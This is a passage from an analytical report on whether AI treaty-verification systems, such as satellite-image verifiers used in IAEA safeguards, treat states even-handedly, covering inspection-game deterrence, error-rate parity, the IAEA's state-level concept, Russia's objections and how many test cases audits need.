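| A's violations harder to see | 49 | 11 | 129 | 269 |

A score shift against A helps B, because the verifier misses fewer of A's violations and the extra false alarms fall on A. B therefore has no reason to report such a shift if it finds one, and some reason to cause one. When A's violations are harder to detect, only B is harmed, so A has no reason to report the problem.

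Combined loss is also a bad guide. With the losses assumed here, the shift raises the total from 258 to 293. But if each miss counts as a loss of 50, the shift lowers the total from 498 to 473, and an engineer who minimized combined loss would keep the shift even though it leaves A worse off.

The formulas leave out the cost of investigating false alarms, which B may bear if it runs the verifier. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes a false-alarm cost for both the inspector and the inspected state. If B's cost is large enough, B will not want the shift either.

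How much a false alarm harms a state depends on how it is resolved. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a scheme for finding nuclear warheads hidden on satellites with a particle beam. The paper sets the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000, estimates at most about ten false alarms, and proposes resolving each with a second inspection at closer range or a higher dose. A state can tolerate a few more false alarms than its rival if they are that easy to resolve, but probably not if each one brings foreign inspectors to a missile factory.

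Theorists disagree about how bad a false accusation is for the accused state. Avenhaus treats it as less bad than being caught cheating. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modeled a nuclear test limit such as the 150-kiloton one and ranked a false accusation as the worst outcome, because a state that is caught cheating has at least gained something from the violation. On that view, a state that faces a high false-alarm rate may have little reason to comply.

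### How low a miss rate has to be

Inspection games are mathematical models of this choice, in which an inspector tries to deter a state that may gain by cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call deterrence the inspectorate's main objective. In the simplest version, a state gets nothing for complying, gains G if it cheats undetected and loses K if caught. Cheating pays on average if m × G is more than (1 − m) × K, so the state complies as long as

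m < K/(K + G)

If the gain equals the penalty, any miss rate below 50% is enough to deter a state. If the gain is three times the penalty, the limit is 25%, and if it is nine times, 10%. If the limit is 25% for two states, miss rates of 5% and 20% deter both despite being very unequal, while miss rates of 24% and 26% deter only one despite being almost equal. Weissenberger notes that small errors near such a limit can have serious consequences, and therefore thinks some safety margin is natural.

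Limits can differ between states, and when they do, equal miss rates are the wrong goal. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower normally needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power. That leaves less time to respond to secret work, and deterring such work takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound. A state that could do more damage before others reacted needs closer monitoring, even if it has done nothing wrong.

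False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish a state for complying. If each false alarm costs the state S, Avenhaus's condition becomes

m < (K − S × f)/(K + G)

Suppose a false alarm harms a state as much as being caught cheating, and the gain from cheating is three times that harm. State A, where 5% of compliant cases cause false alarms, is deterred only if the miss rate is below 23.8%. For the hard-to-read state B, 26% of compliant cases cause false alarms once B has its own lower threshold, so the miss rate must be below 18.5%. Both states have a miss rate of 19.6%, so only A is deterred.

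Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, used similar reasoning to compare the kinds of equality. In their model an authority sets a threshold for each of two groups and wants as little crime as possible. What deters a person is the added risk of punishment from committing a crime, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

added risk = (1 − m) − f

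The authority does best by making this as large as it can in each group. If crimes and innocent acts leave the same traces in both groups, the same threshold is best for both, even if one group is more tempted to commit crimes, and both error rates are equal across the groups. Predictive values generally still differ. To equalize them, the authority would have to take a group's crime rate into account when judging each member, who can't change that rate by behaving well. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) makes the related point that error rates affect people's incentive to earn a good result.

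This is the best argument for equal error rates between states, because it needs no shared idea of fairness. But it assumes that violations are equally easy to detect in both states. For state A's curves, the added risk is greatest at a threshold of 1.25, where both error rates are 10.6% and the added risk is 79 percentage points. For state B with hard-to-see violations, it is greatest at 0.75, where both error rates are 22.7% and the added risk is 55 points. Jung and colleagues say that when traces differ between groups, the best policy need not equalize any of these measures. The authority in their model also doesn't count false alarms as a harm in themselves, and few governments would accept an alarm at one in ten of their compliant sites.

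Their model describes many people rather than one government, but the mathematics stays much the same. An inspector who doesn't know how tempted a government is can treat the crime rate as the probability that it cheats. Weissenberger shows that the argument no longer applies when a rival would probably comply anyway, or would probably cheat anyway. Deterrence then matters little, and the inspector should set the threshold by prior beliefs about that rival, which are the beliefs two governments are least likely to share.

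O'Neill's example shows that predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, can be badly misleading once states respond to the verifier. An old detector flags 30% of violations and 20% of compliant behavior, and an improved one flags 76% and 10%. With the improved detector, the probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. Because cheating is rarer, predictive value also falls, from 63% to 50%. If one state were monitored with the old detector and another with the new one, a requirement of equal predictive value would count the better detector's alarms as less reliable.

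Deterrence also depends on the inspector continuing to verify as promised. Avenhaus finds that when verification produces false alarms, full compliance is not stable if the inspector can choose not to verify. Once the other state always complies, checking produces only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, which restores the other state's incentive to cheat. The inspector can avoid this by publicly committing to a false-alarm rate and continuing to verify. Publishing the error rates would therefore help deter both states from cheating, as well as let them check whether the rates are equal.

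### The mix of facilities

States have different things to inspect. Suppose the verifier is less accurate on chemical plants than on power plants, and state A has mostly power plants while state B has mostly chemical plants. The table shows false alarms among compliant sites.

| | Power plants | Chemical plants | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
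| State B, equal rates by type | 2 of 100 (2%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |
| State B, equal rate overall | 12 of 100 (12%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

If rates are equal for each type of facility, B gets nearly four times as many false alarms as A. If overall rates are equal instead, a power plant in B is six times as likely to cause a false alarm as one in A. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) proves that parity in every subset does not guarantee parity in the whole, or the reverse. The group with the lower rate overall can even have the higher rate in most subsets. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women had the higher rate in four of the six departments that *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) examines. More women had applied to departments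 that rejected most applicants.

Comparing type by type is the better test of the verifier, because the size of B's chemical industry doesn't affect the result. But the result does depend on how the types are defined. If one type were "plants with tall fences" and B put tall fences around all its plants, the verifier could pass the test while flagging far too many of them. B will also care about the total, because it has to answer all 110 alarms whatever their cause.

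An overall rate is easy to manipulate as well. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) observes that a group's false-positive rate falls when more people are correctly rated as safe, even if the number wrongly flagged stays the same. If a state has 124 false alarms among 980 compliant sites, its rate is 12.7%. If its rival then adds 1,500 harmless sites, such as bakeries, to the list and the verifier flags none of them, the rate drops to 5%, though the state still has 124 false accusations to answer.

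Misses need different treatment from false alarms, because a cheating government chooses where to cheat. Suppose the verifier misses 10% of violations at power plants and 50% at ports, and nine tenths of the test cases are power plants. The average miss rate is 14%, but a government that knows these figures will cheat at a port and go undetected half the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. It therefore makes sense to compare states' false alarm rates by facility type and in total, and to compare their miss rates at each state's worst facility type.

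### Equally bad

Parity is flawed because making the verifier worse can achieve it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier misses 19.6% of violations in state A and 55.8% in state B, where violations are hard to see. Discarding 45% of the correct alarms in A would make the miss rates equal. This would not make violations in B any easier to find, and it would expose B to seven more undetected violations for every 20 that occur in A.

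In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many methods for making algorithms fair level down, which means they make groups equal by making results worse for the group that was better off. In cancer screening, this would mean missing tumors in one group because the program misses them in another. They think levelling down can rarely be justified.

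Levelling down is a little easier to justify between rival states than between patients. A patient gains nothing when another patient's tumor goes unnoticed, but state A may well feel safer if B can't see more of A than A can see of B. A government might sign a treaty that leaves both sides equally blind and refuse one that exposes only itself. That is a reason to accept a weaker verifier if the alternative is no treaty, but the treaty would be much worse at deterring cheating. A miss rate of 55.8% deters a state only if the gain from cheating is less than about 0.8 times the penalty, and levelling down would put both states in that position instead of one.

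Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with minimum standards for every group. A treaty could, for example, cap every state's false-alarm rate at 5% and miss rate at 20%. State A would pass, but State B would fail at every threshold. The parties would then have to get better images of B or rely on something other than the model, because making the model less accurate in A would not help them meet the standard.

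Another option is to minimize the error rate in the state where it is highest. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show why this can't give any group a higher error rate than the best model with equal error rates would. Suppose that equal model has a 30% error rate in both states. The model that minimizes the highest rate can't exceed 30% in either state, since the equal model would then beat it, and its rate in one state may be much lower. Their method retrains the model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the groups with high errors. The guarantee of getting within one percentage point of the best possible result for two groups requires about 3,500 rounds and assumes that each round finds the best available model, which nobody can promise for a neural network.

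Diana and colleagues warn that minimizing the worst miss rate alone is trivial. A verifier that flags everything misses nothing, so a treaty would have to cap one error rate and then minimize the other.

Whichever rule the parties choose, it has to cover more than one threshold. O'Neill criticized American officials for rating verification by its chance of detecting a violation, since a single number says nothing about false alarms or about how the two errors trade off. Equal rates at one setting can hide the same kind of problem. Imagine a state C whose scores are 1.5 times as spread out as A's, with compliant sites centered on −0.82 and violations on 2.93. At a threshold of 1.645, C has the same error rates as A. If the parties raise the threshold to 2.5 after too many false alarms, they get this:

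| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.6% | 50% |
| State C | 1.3% | 39% |

C now has twice A's false-alarm rate, although nobody has changed the model. Hardt and colleagues give a condition that would prevent this. Error rates are equal at every threshold if the scores of compliant sites have the same distribution in every state, and the scores of violations do too. That is much harder to achieve than equal rates at one threshold, so the parties might instead agree on a range of thresholds and test the whole range.

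An inspectorate with many member states may also have to choose between models with the same worst-state error. One model might have error rates of 30%, 25% and 10% in three states, and another 30%, 12% and 10%. The method in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) would pick the second, because it minimizes the worst rate, then the next worst, and so on.

But trying to reduce worst-state error can direct effort to the wrong place. The state with the highest error rate may be one that nobody expects to cheat, and hard cases take a lot of effort to check. In the satellite scheme, 0.8% of the targets would take up 16% of the effort, and its designers suggest checking those some other way. Avenhaus reports that in arms control, inspectors should put more effort where a state would gain more from cheating. An inspectorate that followed this advice would accept a higher miss rate in a state with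 little to gain, and would have to explain to the others why it was watching them more closely.

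## Do existing verification bodies promise states equal treatment?

The IAEA promises not to discriminate between states, but it does not promise equal inspections or equal error rates. It pursues the same broad objectives in every state with the same type of agreement, and adjusts the amount of inspection for each state. Russia has argued since 2012 that this leaves room for bias. An inspectorate that inspects one state more than another would also need to show that its AI verifier isn't simply more likely to flag that state in error.

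### Planned detection and planned false alarms

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for its checks, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most states have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their peaceful nuclear material. *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, counted 176 such states in 2020. Three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have agreements that cover only specified items. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, which include the United States, China and Russia, each offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them to inspect. The IAEA has therefore never had to establish that the United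 States, China or Russia declared everything.

Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors try to detect in time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains how an advisory group turned this aim into four numbers: the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The group proposed values for these in 1977.

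The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives planned detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20% (miss rates of 10%, 50% or 80%), depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. The target detection time is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for less dangerous uranium. For false alarms, Hibbs and colleagues cite a looser aim, to keep the probability "as low as possible".

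Both kinds of error arise when inspectors check a plant's accounts. The operator calculates how much material should be present and measures how much there is. Measurements are never exact, so some material appears to be missing even when none has been diverted. Inspectors usually raise an alarm only if the missing amount exceeds two or three times the standard deviation of the measurement error. The table shows two invented plutonium plants with the alarm set at three standard deviations. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms.

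| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 kg | 4 kg |
| Alarm if more than this is missing | 6 kg | 12 kg |
| False-alarm rate | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg | 84% | 16% |

Honest operators run the same small risk of a false alarm at both plants, but a diversion from the second would probably go unnoticed, which is a loss of separation. If both plants used a threshold of 6 kilograms, the second plant's false-alarm rate would be 6.7%, about 50 times the first plant's. Nuclear accounting therefore already uses different thresholds to give different plants the same false-alarm rate.

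The IAEA doesn't always meet its goals. In 2000 it evaluated 276 facilities with material that could go fairly directly into weapons. It fully met its quantity goal at 88% of them and partly met it at another 7%, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2017). *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes how researchers from the IAEA and American institutions estimated the detection probabilities that typical inspections achieve for each stratum, or group of similar items. Figures like these would have to be available state by state before anyone could use them to check for equal treatment.

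### The same objectives, different effort

The IAEA's 1956 Statute is based on the sovereign equality of its members, but that never meant identical inspections. Under the 1971 standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors are to concentrate on material that a state could readily turn into weapons. They are also to take account of each state's nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants from uranium mining to waste.

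The IAEA came closest to uniform treatment with its Safeguards Criteria, which it developed between 1988 and 1995. They set how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility, given the material there. According to its 2022 glossary, the IAEA assumed that any state might be able to make diverted material into a bomb, "regardless of State-specific factors". Identical reactors in different countries would thus get the same inspections.

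But inspectors concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in time. After the program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA began to consider each state as a whole. It has called this approach the state-level concept since 2004 and first described it in detail in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013).

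For each state with a comprehensive agreement, analysts list the technically plausible ways to get material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to use them. For example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. Inspectors have a technical objective for each step, such as detecting the extraction. The analysts then rank the objectives, choose ways to meet them and write a plan for the year.

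Six factors influence these choices:

- the type of agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state
- its fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the quality of its own nuclear accounting system
- whether measures such as remote monitoring are possible there
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate
- the IAEA's past experience in the state

The IAEA describes the factors as objective and excludes political considerations. It reduces its effort most in states that have an Additional Protocol and for which it has drawn the "broader conclusion", meaning it found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear activity. Inspectors don't have to pursue every technical objective in these states every year.

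| Quantity | Equal between states? |
|---|---|
| Broad objectives | Yes, if they have the same type of agreement |
| Technical objectives | Not necessarily |
| Inspection effort | Not necessarily |
| Detection probability, declared material | Yes under the Safeguards Criteria, for the same material and purpose; state-level plans can depart from them |
| Detection probability, secret activities | No figure, only a general description of the effort |
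| False-alarm rate | No stated commitment to equality |

An AI verifier that searches satellite images for hidden plants would mostly do the job in the fifth row, for which the IAEA has no figure that a state could compare with another state's.

### Russia's objections

Russia first objected in closed meetings. In *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, Hibbs (2012) found that most people he asked in Vienna thought the real issue was Russia's relations with the West. He also identified several complaints about safeguards themselves.

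One of Russia's complaints was about double standards. Iran had been heavily criticized for failing to report nuclear activities, while South Korea escaped a finding of non-compliance in 2005 after it failed to report enriching uranium with a laser. Some Western experts agreed with Russia in principle, though many thought South Korea's offense was minor compared with Iran's long record of deception. Hibbs points out that the case had nothing to do with the state-level concept. The complaint still shows how a dispute about unequal judgments can be confused with one about unequal inspections.

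Russia also worried that the state-specific factors would be subjective. The IAEA responded in 2013 and 2014 with the list of six factors, which it calls exhaustive, and said it would discuss them with each state. The list stops officials from adding others, but someone still has to judge how well a state cooperates. Some parts of that are easy to count, such as late reports, but others are harder, such as how responsive a government has been to questions.

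The most persistent complaint is about intelligence that one state supplies about another. In *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, Hibbs (2014) reports Russia's fear that self-interested governments would mislead the IAEA. The IAEA replied that such information is a very small part of what it uses, compared with around 700,000 accounting entries a year from states themselves, and that it checks the information and raises any concerns with the accused state first. The small volume isn't very reassuring, since one tip can start an investigation when thousands of routine entries may not. But intelligence can also prevent a false alarm. Hibbs recalls that in 2002 Russia itself gave the IAEA information supporting the agency's doubts about claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons program.

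Finally, Russia wanted the 35-member Board of Governors to approve the concept. The IAEA's staff maintained that they already had the authority to carry it out.

Western governments strongly supported the IAEA. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, described the 2013 report as a blueprint for the next logical step in safeguards, and the response to it as "decidedly vitriolic". Russia was not the only state to object, however. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013) notes that many states opposed mentioning the state-level concept in that year's safeguards resolution. In 2015 the member states agreed that the IAEA should develop its state-level approaches in consultation with each state and strictly within existing agreements. The IAEA reported in 2019 that they later welcomed the 2014 clarifications. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the IAEA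 had updated the approaches for the first 53 states by 2016, but VCDNP's *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) found the concept still under debate.

In 2025 Russia's delegate told a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia was still waiting for a comprehensive report for the Board to approve (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). In 2026, when the approaches had been in use for about 25 years, he went further and called them "merely an experiment" by the IAEA's staff and interested states until the Board had considered such a report (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

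Tariq Rauf, a former head of the IAEA's verification policy office, gives a more balanced account in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), an interview published by PIR Center, a Russian research institute. Rauf thinks reliance on intelligence helped to politicize the concept. States that supply intelligence may forbid the IAEA to share it with the accused state, and the IAEA can't verify it independently. He accepts that intelligence can justify asking questions, but wants other evidence before the agency does more. He also notes that much of the push for the concept came from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories, and that the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. Still, he thinks the agency's reputation for independence has improved considerably under its current head, Rafael Grossi.

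Rauf also shows why an inspectorate cannot fully control the consequences of a false alarm. Iran came under attack within two weeks of an IAEA report of May 31, 2025. He rejects the idea that the report was the basis for the attack, but understands why observers connected the two. A state that sees this sequence will probably want very strong assurances about false alarms.

None of these arguments rests on a measured error rate. Russia and its supporters have shown that the system could be biased, and the IAEA has described procedures that should prevent bias. Hibbs and colleagues find that the IAEA's two explanations lack detail on how its evaluation groups avoid bias. Whatever Russia's motives are, it is fair to ask the IAEA to publish more about its performance indicators and quality checks, as Hibbs and colleagues recommend. They don't consider this information particularly sensitive.

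### AI inside the IAEA

The IAEA has far more information than its analysts can easily review. It acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Oak Ridge's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*. It also uses software to collect documents from the web and has built a machine-learning prototype that ranks them by relevance and matches them to stages of the fuel cycle.

Even when people still read the documents, a ranking tool influences which evidence they see. If it works better in English than in Korean, analysts may overlook a suspicious Korean paper, or see a country's suspicious English papers and miss the Korean ones that explain them. This could matter most for states with little declared nuclear material, where inspections produce little information and the IAEA relies more on outside sources.

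The Oak Ridge researchers say labeled training images are scarce, partly because of secrecy and partly because there have been few past violations. The forged satellite images they warn about could also be used to incriminate a rival state, which would raise that state's false-alarm rate however well the model was trained.

The IAEA's January 2025 workshop brought 30 outside AI experts to Vienna. Its summary says that models need "high-quality, relevant, and representative" training data, but doesn't specify what the data should represent. A training set could mirror the world's nuclear plants and still contain very few from India. The summary also suggests that the IAEA develop internal satellite imagery benchmarks to test models under safeguards conditions. This is the most useful suggestion for equal treatment, provided that the benchmarks report false alarms and misses separately for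 each state.

The summary recommends that humans continue to draw the conclusions and that the quality of AI outputs be checked for as long as a system is in use. It also favors smaller, more transparent models for some tasks, which would make it easier to explain to a state why the model flagged one of its sites. These suggestions were meant to inform the IAEA's internal policies and don't commit the agency to anything.

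### An ethics study with no error rates

Murphy and Barr, in *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, come closest to asking whether safeguards AI would treat states fairly. Murphy works at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, and Barr at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The US Department of Energy funded the study.

They imagined a system that the IAEA might use in 2031. It watches live satellite video, traces vehicles back from the boundary of a site and picks out unusual routes. Based on the places along those routes, it then searches public records, social media and scientific literature. A central program combines the results and gives analysts an estimate of how likely it is that the state is misusing a facility or diverting material. Providing that estimate comes close to recommending a conclusion, which the 2025 workshop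 said AI can't do.

The paper's example route runs from a research reactor in Oak Ridge to a supplier of valves and fittings in Knoxville. It is only an illustration, but it suggests how error rates could differ between states. A model trained on normal traffic around American laboratories might flag ordinary deliveries as suspicious in a country where laboratories buy their parts from a state warehouse.

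In September 2022, 15 people from the Department of Energy's side discussed the system in an online workshop. They started from goals and requirements that IEEE, an engineers' association, had written for certifying AI systems, and chose those that seemed useful to the IAEA or attractive to its member states. They expected states to worry about false accusations and "unjustified bias", and thought clear rules for governing the system would reassure states. They also recommended that a person periodically check the system for bias.

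The word "unjustified" is important because the state-level concept treats some differences between states as justified. The participants did not settle which ones. They discussed "protected characteristics", which in discrimination law means traits such as race or sex that should not affect a decision. Murphy and Barr suggest that for states these could include proprietary and confidential safeguards information. But confidentiality is a reason to keep information secret, not to ignore it when judging a state. A state's alliances or political system would be a better parallel. Its stock of plutonium would not qualify, since the IAEA openly uses it to plan inspections.

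The workshop produced no error-rate test because there was no working system to test. Murphy and Barr left metrics and consultation with people from other countries for later work. Until that consultation takes place, the study records what Americans thought other states would want. Rauf's point about the American origins of the state-level concept also applies to this study, and a Russian delegate would probably raise it.

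### Different inspections, the same verifier

A verifier's error rates can be equal across states even if some states are inspected more than others, as long as the rates cover only the cases the verifier examines. Suppose states A and B each have 980 compliant sites and 20 violations. The inspectorate examines every site in A and a random 30% of the sites in B.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
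| False-alarm rate, examined sites | 5% | 5% |
| Miss rate, examined violations | 20% | 20% |
| Total false alarms | 49 | About 15 |
| Violations not caught, out of 20 | 4 | About 15 |

State A has over three times as many false alarms as State B, although the verifier is equally accurate in both. A's complaint is therefore about the inspection plan, and the inspectorate can answer it by pointing to an agreed factor, such as A's larger stock of plutonium. If the inspectorate published only the total number of false alarms for each state, nobody could tell whether A's extra alarms came from more inspections or from a higher false alarm rate per inspection.

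The frequency of examinations also affects how many false alarms a state faces. If a compliant site has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each examination and the errors are independent, a site examined monthly has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the error comes from something permanent, such as a fence, that yearly chance stays near 5%, but an affected site raises an alarm every month. States with different inspection schedules therefore need to know both the rate per examination and the rate per year.

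A treaty could also require that the same evidence get the same score in every state. The inspectorate would use the six factors to decide where to look, but the verifier would not use them when scoring the evidence. This would prevent a state's past conduct from counting against it in both the inspection plan and the score. Leaving out the state's name would not be enough, because a model can often recognize a country from its roofs, roads or writing.

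However, the rule would not guarantee equal error rates. In the earlier tall-fence example, the model scored a fence the same way everywhere, yet B had more than twice A's false-alarm rate. To make the rates equal, B would need a higher threshold, so the same score could raise an alarm in A but not in B.

The two plutonium plants offer a precedent for this. A shortfall of 7 kilograms raises an alarm at the first plant but not at the second, where measurements are less exact and the same shortfall is weaker evidence. Operators could exaggerate their measurement errors to get a more lenient threshold, but inspectors take their own measurements and can estimate the operator's errors separately. A threshold for satellite images would need a similar check, since a state could put up fences around innocent plants to have it relaxed.

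When inspectors visit some states less often, the verifier can also become less accurate there than elsewhere over time, because those states supply fewer checked cases for training the next model. Inspectors would then have little data from those states with which to notice the problem. A few randomly chosen inspections in every state, including the most trusted ones, would reduce it.

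## How many test cases does it take to show that a verifier is even-handed?

Comparing false-alarm rates usually takes several hundred compliant cases from each state, which is more than most states have of any one type of facility. Miss rates are harder to compare because real violations are so rare that auditors would have to stage or simulate most of their test cases. With the cases they could realistically get, auditors would detect a very large gap between two states but would often fail to detect a moderate one.

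### Comparing two false-alarm rates

Suppose the verifier's true false-alarm rate is 5% in state A and 10% in state B. An auditor runs it on some compliant sites in each state and compares the shares flagged. Chance alone will make the shares differ a little, so the auditor reports a gap only if the difference is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time between equal rates. This is called testing at the 5% level. The test's power is its probability of detecting a gap that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For true rates p1 and p2, with average p, the number of sites needed in each state is

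n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. For 5% and 10%, n is 435. The same formula works for misses, with violations in place of compliant sites.

| True rates in A and B | Cases needed per state |
|---|---|
| False alarms, 5% and 6% | About 8,200 |
| False alarms, 5% and 10% | 435 |
| False alarms, 5% and 12.6% (all of B's scores 0.5 higher) | 217 |
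| Misses, 20% and 30% | 294 |
| Misses, 19.6% and 55.8% (B's violations harder to see) | 27 |

Few facilities are available for testing. Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, gathered usable images of 185 nuclear power plants from around the world. Even if two states each had half of these plants, an auditor could reliably distinguish a 5% false-alarm rate in one state only from a rate of about 18% or higher in the other. The roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards average only about seven per state.

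The *Aperture* collection also has seven Indian nuclear plants. A test this small can show that a verifier's false-alarm rate is high, but not that it is low. If the verifier raised no false alarms at the seven plants, its false-alarm rate for Indian plants could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. Two false alarms would be fairly good evidence that the rate is above 5%, because a 5% rate would produce two or more only 4.4% of the time.

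The uncertainty would matter even if those seven were all the plants India had. An auditor who tested every one would know exactly how the verifier judged them that day, but the verifier will later process new images of them, and perhaps images of plants nobody declared.

### Thirty violations and no misses

Suppose the parties stage 30 violations in state B and the verifier catches all of them. If its true miss rate were 9.5%, it would still catch all 30 about 5% of the time, since 0.905 to the 30th power is about 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes 59 violations without a miss, or 93 if the verifier misses one.

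Thirty staged violations per state would still be useful. The table above shows that 27 are enough to detect a gap as large as the one between states A and B when state B's violations are hard to see. No test on compliant sites would reveal that gap.

### Failing to find a gap

An auditor who finds no significant gap may have had too few cases to detect one. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless items in English and 2 of 12 harmless items whose language was unknown. The gap of 8 percentage points was not significant, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The gap would have had to be roughly 36 to 41 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

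Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend turning the question round with equivalence testing, a method that drug regulators use to check that two medicines work alike. The parties first agree on a margin, the largest gap they will tolerate. The auditor starts from the assumption that the gap is at least that large, and the verifier passes only if the data are strong enough to reject the assumption. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a simple way to do this at the 5% level, which is to calculate the 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies within the margin. (It is 90% because the method tests separately, at 5% each, whether the gap is too large in either direction.)

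Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. The verifier passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

| False alarms in A | False alarms in B | Gap in points (90% interval) | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 (−8.0 to 8.0) | Insufficient | Insufficient |
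| 22 of 435 | 30 of 435 | 1.8 (−0.8 to 4.5) | Pass | Insufficient |
| 22 of 435 | 60 of 435 | 8.7 (5.5 to 12.0) | Fail | Fail |

In the first row the two rates are identical, and the verifier still doesn't pass.

If both true rates are 5%, a test with 80% power needs 326 compliant sites per state for a margin of 5 points and 2,034 for a margin of 2. A margin of 5 points is loose when the rate is 5%, since the verifier could pass even if B's rate were nearly twice A's. Huang and Hooker's insurance audit limits both the difference and the ratio between groups, and a treaty could do the same.

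Equivalence testing also gives developers a better incentive, because they need a large sample to get a clean result. With an ordinary test, they are more likely to get one by testing on as few sites as possible.

The parties would have to fix the margin, the sample and the formula before anyone saw the data. Two governments that agreed on a margin but not on a formula could reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used local risk figures in a way that partly stood in for race. They found no significant effect at any company with the usual formula, but a significant effect at all 34 with a corrected one. At 16, the effect was also large enough to count as a violation.

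Verdicts close to the margin are also less stable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals contained the limit changed, while none of the other 43 did. The verdict of insufficient information helps because it replaces a pass or a fail in the cases where the computer's arithmetic might have decided the result.

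### A thousand images of twenty sites

A satellite can photograph the same plant every week, so an auditor could easily collect 1,000 images from 20 sites. They would be worth far fewer than 1,000 independent cases, because a permanent feature such as a fence tends to cause the same error every time. With N images in total, m images per site, and a correlation r between the verifier's errors on images of the same site, the effective number of cases is

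N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 20 sites, 50 images of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent cases is 39. More images of the same sites would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed the number of sites divided by the correlation, which is 40 here. To match 435 independent cases at that correlation, an auditor would need at least 218 sites, however many images there were of each.

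The same problem occurs in medicine. In one comparison in *Same Model, Different People*, two groups of 43 and 31 hospital readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients. The repetition is much greater in the seismic study mentioned earlier, in which about 8,500 recordings came from 90 explosions.

### Past and staged violations

Past violations are the most realistic test cases, but there are few of them and they come from a small number of states. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three undeclared places in Iran. Testing a verifier on those would show nothing about its miss rate in any other state. Known violations may also be easier to detect than the ones nobody has caught. Because the best-known cases have been in the news for years, a verifier trained on public data may already have learned the answers.

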